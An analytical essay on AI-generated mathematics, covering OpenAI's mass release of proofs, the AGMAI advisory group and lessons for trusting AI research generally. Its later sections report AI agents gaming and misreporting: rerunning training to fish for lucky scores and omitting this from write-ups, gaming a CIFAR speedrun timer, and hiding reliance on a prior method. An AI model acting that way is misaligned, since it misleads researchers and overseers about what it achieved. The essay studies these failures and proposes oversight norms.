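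Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed, predicting in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that the meaning of understanding has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and doesn't think that is necessarily a fault. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a machine proof can never be understood. But the medallists' complaint is partly that the companies leave the interpretation to other mathematicians, and Nguyen's historical examples don't address that.

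On 17 September, Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Four days later he appeared as a member of the new advisory group.

### Nine advisers

OpenAI wanted an external advisory board, but the mathematicians it approached preferred to set up an independent group and invite others to join. OpenAI agreed. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists the members as François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Several had already dealt with AI and mathematics in other roles. Wood had criticized the missing credit in the unit distance proof, Hairer and Srivastava had worked on First Proof, and Tillmann is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union.

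The group will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, and it publishes its recommendations. The members take no payment. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) adds that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and communications support. Apart from confidentiality requirements, the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public or whose advice they can seek. These are good protections against pressure from OpenAI, but the group has no power to make companies follow its advice.

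On 21 September, the day AGMAI went public, OpenAI announced in its post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not say which ones. This gave AGMAI an urgent first task, because anyone working on a well-known problem now had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it.

The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and more than 600 replied. Eight days after its launch, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026). "A clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, so some of the recommendations may have lacked majority support.

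### The advice and the release

AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that do so anyway, and is based on three principles. Companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If they release mathematics that nobody understands, they must make sure that people come to understand it, and help pay for that work. Mathematicians, not companies, should direct the work.

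If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants it to go through the usual steps of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Most of its detailed recommendations are for papers that nobody yet understands. When OpenAI published its results on 6 October, a week after the recommendations came out, it said it had drawn on them. The table compares the recommendations with what OpenAI did, based on its announcement and what readers found in the papers.

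| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Said it would continue |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had them |
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model found it independently | Published papers that Calegari says violate standards of attribution; promised better citations in future releases |
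| Have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction | Published papers that Calegari calls "atrociously written"; promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with procedures for revisions and citations; said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
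| Don't use the results to market models | Announced them together with its plan to release the model that produced them |
| Give the model, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what has not been formalized | Provided Lean proofs for about 42% of the papers, and promised more |
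| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem, how the problems were chosen and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems |
| Fund the work of understanding, through existing non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, without giving a sum or saying who would choose them |

The only recommendation OpenAI clearly followed in full was to publish quickly, which was one of the easiest. It partly followed AGMAI's requests on disclosure and formal proof. It reported how many problems it had attempted, an improvement on the August release, which gave no such count. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure as 300 formalized main results among 719 remaining manuscripts. Buzzard's later check of the Lean code suggests this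 figure is too high.

AGMAI had said that companies should improve their papers themselves before release, and that language models make substantial improvements easy. It acknowledged that the models might not reach the standard expected of a mathematician, but said that companies should still try. So although a week was not long to improve more than 700 papers, the failures in attribution and writing are the hardest to excuse, apart from the continued testing.

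*OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s reporting, reports that AGMAI did not rate how far OpenAI had followed its advice and said this was ultimately for the mathematical community to judge. OpenAI's spokesperson likewise left it to the wider community to judge the scientific value of the results.

### How quickly should companies publish?

OpenAI told *Nature* that it had followed AGMAI's advice by releasing the results without waiting for people to check them, or even to understand them all. This is accurate to the extent that AGMAI did want prompt release. Buzzard supported the decision, arguing that people waste their effort if they keep trying to prove a theorem that already has a proof.

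The case for speed was especially strong after 21 September, because a doctoral student could have spent another year on a problem without knowing it was on OpenAI's list. Delay would also have left OpenAI as the only organization that knew which parts of mathematics were still open.

Other mathematicians were more worried about the quantity of papers. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it shocking and asked why OpenAI had to release hundreds of solutions together. Specialists in a field got dozens of results at once, when they could perhaps have absorbed one important result a month, with time to write it up properly and invite people to talk about it. The medallists had warned in September that producing answers faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground".

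A company could try to satisfy both sides by naming the solved problems immediately and publishing the proofs over several months. This would keep a student from spending a year on a problem that had already been solved, but claims without published proofs could become roadblocks of the kind Jaffe and Quinn described in 1993. If a proof then turned out to be wrong, mathematicians in the field would have stopped working on the problem for no reason. Publishing the proofs at once let readers find mistakes such as the sign error that invalidated three OpenAI papers.

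Once a company has the proofs, prompt release seems better than secrecy. People who want a slower pace have a stronger argument about the earlier decision to run the model on 4,000 problems. Stopping, as AGMAI requested, would have avoided the choice between release and secrecy.

Alpöge, who works for a competitor of OpenAI, acknowledged that some people might have to end projects early and that there would be some regrettable cases. He wanted to set that aside for the moment because he thought the release was plainly a momentous event in the history of mathematics, though doing so is easier for someone with a job at an AI company than for someone finishing a thesis.

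### Advising the companies or refusing to work with them

Hairer had signed the medallists' statement calling on companies to act, so he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of them then asked for advice. He also asked how mathematicians could keep complaining about poor scholarship if they would not explain how to do better. He thought a refusal would let OpenAI present them as "a bunch of out of touch luddites".

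He also saw risks. Nine people can't represent a profession with strong and conflicting opinions, and he expected AI companies to try to use any statement by the group in their publicity.

Jérôme Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that the advice was useful. He wrote that companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been "interested in the slightest", and he thought mathematicians should spend their energy on organizing themselves. Buzzi is probably right that ignorance was not the main problem, since OpenAI does employ mathematicians, and any of them could have recognized the faults in its August and October papers. But public advice, unlike private advice, gives everyone else a written standard to hold the company to, and most of the entries in the left-hand column of the table come from it.

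The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) went much further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the publication of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" and accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's advice, the request to stop testing on internal models.

AGMAI's wording leaves it somewhat unclear how central that request was. The group says it does not endorse the practice and asks companies to stop, which the blog post *A Modest Proposal* calls "a strong demand". But the group also says "ideally", and nearly all of its document covers what to do if companies continue. OpenAI could follow much of that advice without accepting the first paragraph, and could still truthfully say it had consulted the group. Hairer had predicted this sort of use.

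AHM's approach avoids lending a company respectability, but a boycott by academics would not stop a model that already works with so little human help. A boycott might have more effect on recruitment, since companies want mathematicians to join them, and on endorsements. In the week before the Leiden Declaration appeared, OpenAI released a video in which Tao praised the research potential of its products. By September he was one of the 25 medallists.

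By late November, neither approach had visibly changed the companies' basic practice. OpenAI kept announcing solutions to famous problems. Anthropic's release of the Riemann proof met AGMAI's request for a formal proof better than most of OpenAI's papers did, but the proof came from an internal model and was released without a readable paper. After Anthropic's announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics called for democratic oversight of AI companies, which it now described as a threat to society as well as to mathematics.

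### A two-tier field

AGMAI objects to internal models mainly over access. In remarks that 王 relays, it warned of a two-tier system in which company laboratories advance faster than other mathematicians, who are cut off from their own subject.

Companies have models that nobody outside can use, and some mathematicians can't afford the best public ones. The gap between internal and public models has varied a good deal. In February, the companies' internal systems did far better than public models on First Proof's lemmas. By October, a system that outsiders could run solved nearly all of the new problems. But a month later, the Riemann hypothesis required an internal Anthropic model.

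Even a short lead can give a company first pick of the open problems, so a promise to release its model eventually doesn't remove this advantage. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems within six weeks of the start of its training. If OpenAI had released the model the day after it published the results, everyone could have used it for their own work, but OpenAI would still have had first pick.

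The difference in tools may also affect what mathematicians study. The Leiden Declaration warns that people may choose questions because AI can answer them rather than because experts consider them important. Universities short of money may also accept partnerships on a company's terms. Marco Gualtieri of the University of Toronto writes in *Mathematics and the LLM* (Gualtieri, 2026), a letter due to appear in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, that the leading companies seem to want "the privatization of all scientific inquiry", which they would sell back to researchers by subscription. But he also thinks language models could help mathematicians escape extreme specialization and lead to more ambitious mathematics.

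### Stopping, sharing or building

The most direct remedy is for companies to keep their models away from open problems until the models are available to other people. OpenAI says it has to evaluate internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields. It does need hard tests, but unpublished theorems like those in First Proof can show what a model can do without taking an open problem away from anyone. There may not be enough such theorems for a company's purposes, and proving one attracts much less publicity. A company that stopped alone would also lose the famous problems to its competitors.

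AGMAI's other suggestion was that companies share their tools. According to Capucci's (2026) summary, AGMAI thinks companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. OpenAI says it is "working to responsibly release" the model behind the October results. Releasing it as a product would give mathematicians outside the company access, but not those who can't pay, unless universities or OpenAI covered the cost.

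The Leiden document calls for university, national or international laboratories for automated mathematics, with their own administration and money and publicly funded computing, so that mathematicians need not depend on companies at all. Many research grants could cover the computing time for a typical October result, but training a model that good costs vastly more. A public laboratory would therefore need either a great deal of money or access to a strong model that somebody else had trained. According to Harvard CMSA, the October summit at Harvard favoured partnerships between universities, industry and government, with mathematicians guiding them.

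It is easier to keep the checking of proofs public. In CMS Notes' *After Leiden*, a signatory asks the Canadian Mathematical Society to support the declaration. One remedy the signatory lists is that people should be able to check a result without proprietary access. People can check the Riemann proof this way, even though a private model helped to find it.

Unpublished ideas are harder to protect. The Leiden document says that nobody should use mathematicians' material as training data without consent. It calls for publishing agreements that let authors opt out, model licences drawn up by mathematical societies, and legal help for researchers who negotiate with companies. Most of these measures would protect finished papers, but they would do less for a half-written proof that somebody pastes into a chatbot, which is what worried people after the Navier–Stokes dispute. A useful guarantee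 would have to cover both training and reading by staff, and let an outsider check that the company had complied. OpenAI offered nothing of this kind in its October announcement.

In the meantime, the Leiden document asks mathematicians to consider using smaller or non-proprietary systems, and to consider whether preserving the subject's values might be "worth a delay in obtaining results". A delay is a lot to ask of someone who thinks a rival or a company may publish first.

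## What does this say about trusting AI research in other fields?

Anyone can now believe the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. Hardly any AI research outside mathematics can be believed without trusting the people and systems that produced it. Klowden and Tao call mathematics a suitable "sandbox" for exploring how AI will affect the sciences, but its lessons apply only to fields that have some substitute for a proof assistant.

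### Why an untrusted author can be acceptable

The Riemann proof had an exact statement, a complete check that was easy to run, and several independent checkers. When all of these are in place, the author's honesty and competence no longer matter. Kleppmann (2025) applied the same reasoning to software in *Prediction*, writing that he would rather have AI-generated code with a proof of correctness than handwritten code.

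An exact statement also helps people settle arguments. In 2011 a mathematician named Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the usual starting point for arithmetic, contradict each other. Klowden and Tao recall that this was very far from mainstream opinion, but nobody had to appeal to opinion, because somebody pointed out a subtle flaw, and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim.

In their daily work, most mathematicians have relied on a weaker check that Klowden and Tao call "smell", the impression an experienced reader gets of an argument before checking any of its steps. Polished AI prose makes this impression much less reliable.

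### What volume does to a weaker check

Suppose a journal receives 120 papers, 100 of them right and 20 wrong. Its reviewers pass 95% of the right papers and 5% of the wrong ones. They accept 95 right papers and one wrong one, so about 99% of what the journal publishes is right.

Now suppose people use AI to submit another 880 papers, all wrong but as polished as the rest. Only 100 of the 1,000 submissions are now right. The reviewers work just as carefully as before and accept the same 95 right papers, but they also accept 5% of the 900 wrong ones, which is 45. Only 95 of the 140 accepted papers, or about 68%, are right. To get back to 99%, the reviewers could accept only one of the wrong papers.

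A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. About 90 right papers and two wrong ones would then pass both, so 98% of the accepted papers would be right. But if both reviewers miss the same errors, as two copies of one language model might, the figure stays at 68%. A sound kernel accepts no wrong proofs, so submitting many bad ones only wastes computing time.

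AI can produce more results than people can check, even when most of them are right. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible security flaws. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, and the projects' maintainers had fixed 97. If the unreviewed ones were equally accurate, they would include about 19,000 real flaws and 1,900 false alarms. But nobody outside Anthropic had looked at them, and the reviewed ones may not have been typical.

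### Proofs about software

Mathematicians' methods extend most easily to software, because a program is a precise object that people can prove theorems about. Such proof is called formal verification, and it used to take too much work for most programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a collaboration with a company called Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

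The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs but never all of them. The team turned each test into a theorem about every input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) give the details:

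| | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Code | 239 test entry points in 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V processors, in some cases after Claude had patched bugs |
| Inputs | Every input smaller than 64 MB |
| Guarantee | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Assumptions | One thread, no dynamic linking, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux behaves |
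| Left out | Bugs that these tests can't reach, larger inputs, multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware |

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which attackers often exploit. An assertion is a condition a programmer writes into the code, such as "this number is positive". The guarantee therefore covers much less than correctness. A library for unpacking compressed files could return the wrong contents every time and still satisfy its theorem if its test contained no assertion about the contents.

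Within those limits, the result is strong. The theorems are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also weren't trivial. According to OpenNET, the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat. The proofs run to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET, or a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). As with the Riemann proof, people can rely on them without reading them.

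Another part of the project shows how people can test a specification. Anthropic produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The proof can't establish that the description matches real Python, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. This is good evidence that the description is accurate, but the test was possible only because a trusted version of Python already existed.

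Descriptions of verified software are often less careful than the theorems proved about it. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, but says that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that the phrase alone gives him little confidence in a system. One example is SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025 the company behind it, Succinct Labs, announced a joint effort with Nethermind to verify all of the system's core chips in Lean. By the following May, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discussed a bug in the system and explained that the verification had established strong properties for only certain parts of it.

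AI can make this confusion worse when it writes the specification as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had a model formalize one of the company's software packages, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real and recommend this way of finding them, but say such a run doesn't yet answer the question "is this code correct?" They work for a verification company, so they benefit if specifications seem difficult, but Buzzard's examination of OpenAI's Lean files supports their view.

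### Experiments have no kernel

Much AI research consists of claims like "this training method makes models better at solving problems". Such claims are about what happens when somebody trains a model, so a proof can't establish them. A reader has to trust that the researchers ran the experiment they describe, made fair comparisons and reported all the results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can do this kind of research. Owen and Bye's organization, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

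Sol's and Fable's techniques both fell far short of the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, it achieved 15%, apparently because Sol copied older methods it had access to. Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

The write-ups gave a better impression. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a new technique does nothing, so its runs differ from the standard method's only by luck. With one run each, the new technique scores higher half the time. But the best of ten runs beats a single standard run ten times out of eleven, because all eleven runs are equally likely to score highest and ten of them use the new technique.

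According to Owen and Bye, the agents' transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' techniques in detail without making clear that these did little or were already known. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

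This was one task with one human method for comparison, and the models have already changed. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably seen the human paper during training. Its technique came from a partial reimplementation of that method, which its write-up didn't mention. First Proof's referees had found the same fault in mathematical proofs, but there it affected only who got credit. In Epoch's test, the omission also misled readers about what the model could do, because the test was meant to show whether it could invent something.

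Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked agents to carry out whole studies. They took two questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, and had those researchers judge the agents' papers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model working in different software failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the Princeton team recorded its predictions before the runs.

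Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on someone else's treatment of their own question. But Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the agents' logs, so others can judge whether the rejections were fair. Like Epoch, they found that the agents were much better at running experiments than at interpreting them.

Agents do better when a single number defines success. In one contest, programmers compete to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in the shortest time. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, after two other leading models had failed to improve it. But Fable also gamed the measurement, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do substantial regrading to isolate the real speedup. Timing a program is as easy as checking a formal proof with a kernel,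 but it checks only the time. This is another example of Goodhart's law, though here people could still correct for it.

*From Solvers to Research* warns that a learned model's critique doesn't have the same standing as a proof assistant's check. That general warning applies to AI reviewers, which would be the obvious way to keep up with AI researchers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly says that one such reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviews that also considered the files behind each paper revealed three kinds of failure.

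### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Researchers can prove some claims in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. For example, they might prove that a program cannot send data out of its sandbox, or that slightly changing the brightness of an image never changes a classifier's answer. For other claims, such as that a model is honest, they would first need to define the terms.

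Suppose someone defines an honest system as one that never asserts a sentence it considers more likely false than true. A system could meet this definition by saying nothing. It could also mislead people by choosing which true things to mention, much as the agents in Epoch's test did when they described their techniques. "Considers" would also need a definition that applies to a network of billions of numbers.

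This is misformalization on a larger scale. When Lean's minus sign behaves oddly, an expert can compare it with ordinary subtraction, and Anthropic could compare its description of Python with Python itself. But there is no trusted version of honesty or safety to test a definition against. Looking for counterexamples helps, but a definition's surviving the ones people think of is much weaker evidence than 1.7 million comparisons.

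*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) probably makes the best case for formal guarantees. Its approach needs a mathematical world model of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a system that runs a chemical plant, the world model might describe how opening each valve changes the pressure, including how uncertain engineers are about it. The specification might be that the chance of an explosion in any year is below one in a million. The proof would cover every situation the world model allows, whereas testers can only try some of them. A capable system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, but a valid proof wouldn't depend on how it behaved during tests. People could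 inspect the world model and specification even if they couldn't understand the system itself.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) states the opposing view well. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that for AI systems acting in the physical world, it can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of that world. In the plant example, the proof applies to the valves in the equations, but a real valve may have corroded. The difficulty is much greater for harms that involve people. Proving that a chatbot's advice will never lead anyone to hurt themselves would require a mathematical model of how people respond to advice, and nobody has one.

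Dickson seems right about the dangers that worry people most. But in 2024 critics could also object that proofs about complicated systems would take far too much work. That objection is much weaker now that Claude has written proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks. Faster proof-writing makes the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues more practical where the relevant world is itself software, such as the sandbox around an AI agent or the code that controls what it can access. It doesn't help with writing down what "safe" means, so that becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

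Most alignment research is experimental, and AI companies increasingly want AI to do it. The journal example is too optimistic here, because it assumes that nobody designed the wrong papers to get past the reviewers. Training that rewards a model for work that reviewers like may teach it to produce wrong papers that they will accept. If reviewers passed 30% of the 900 wrong papers instead of 5%, they would accept 270 wrong papers and 95 right ones, so only 26% of the accepted papers would be right. The consequences could also be worse than in mathematics, because a company might rely on a wrong paper when it decides that a model is safe to release.

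### Norms that work without a formal proof

Mathematicians have asked AI companies to disclose failed attempts, and disclosure matters more for experiments than for proofs. If a model proves one theorem that Lean accepts after failing on 3,999 other problems, the theorem is just as true as if the model had succeeded on its first attempt, though the failures are evidence about the model's ability. If a model runs 4,000 experiments and reports the best one, the failures can change what the result means, because one of the 4,000 would look good by luck alone. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, says that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are "biased towards successes", which makes them hard to generalize.

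Asking an agent to list its failures isn't enough, since Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye learned about the agents' motives from the transcripts. A complete log that the agent can't edit would therefore be more useful than a promise to be open. Researchers can also state in advance how many runs they will do and what would count as success, which makes any extra runs easy to see.

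Independent replication can be used in other fields too, though it can mean several things. *From Solvers to Research* distinguishes rebuilding a formal proof from its files, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Experiments can be replicated in similar ways. Running the same code again with different random numbers would have exposed the lucky scores in Epoch's test, but it wouldn't expose a bug in the code, which would produce the same wrong result each time. To catch a bug, somebody has to write new code from the description in the paper, preferably without using the same model, which might make the same mistake.

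Replication is expensive when one attempt takes thousands of hours of GPU time. But much of the cost used to be paying for skilled people's time, and AI agents are already good at the engineering. If agents repeated experiments as readily as they run new ones, journals could ask for a replication before publishing at least the cheaper experiments.

Some judgements, such as whether a set of tests is good enough, can't be replicated mechanically. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests a method for software that might also work for research. An agent records each such judgement in an evidence file, along with its reasons and the inputs it relied on. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the inputs are still accurate. If an input changes, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. No program can check the reasons, but other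 agents or people can revisit them later, and better models may find what the first one overlooked. This makes old judgements easier to correct, though a wrong one can still do damage before anyone corrects it.

Finally, a named person could answer for each result and explain it, as Tao proposes for mathematics. A fluent explanation is weaker evidence in an experimental field than in mathematics, because people can explain a mechanism that has no effect. In Epoch's test, the agents wrote long explanations of such mechanisms. Examiners should therefore ask about things the person could know only from examining the experiment, such as what happens to the score without the new component, how much it varies between identical runs, and which result would have changed the person's mind.

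Such a person also has a reputation to lose, which a model doesn't, and might understand only one or two experiments a month well enough to answer these questions. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents would then have to choose which results to put forward, much as human authors used to before sending a paper to a journal.
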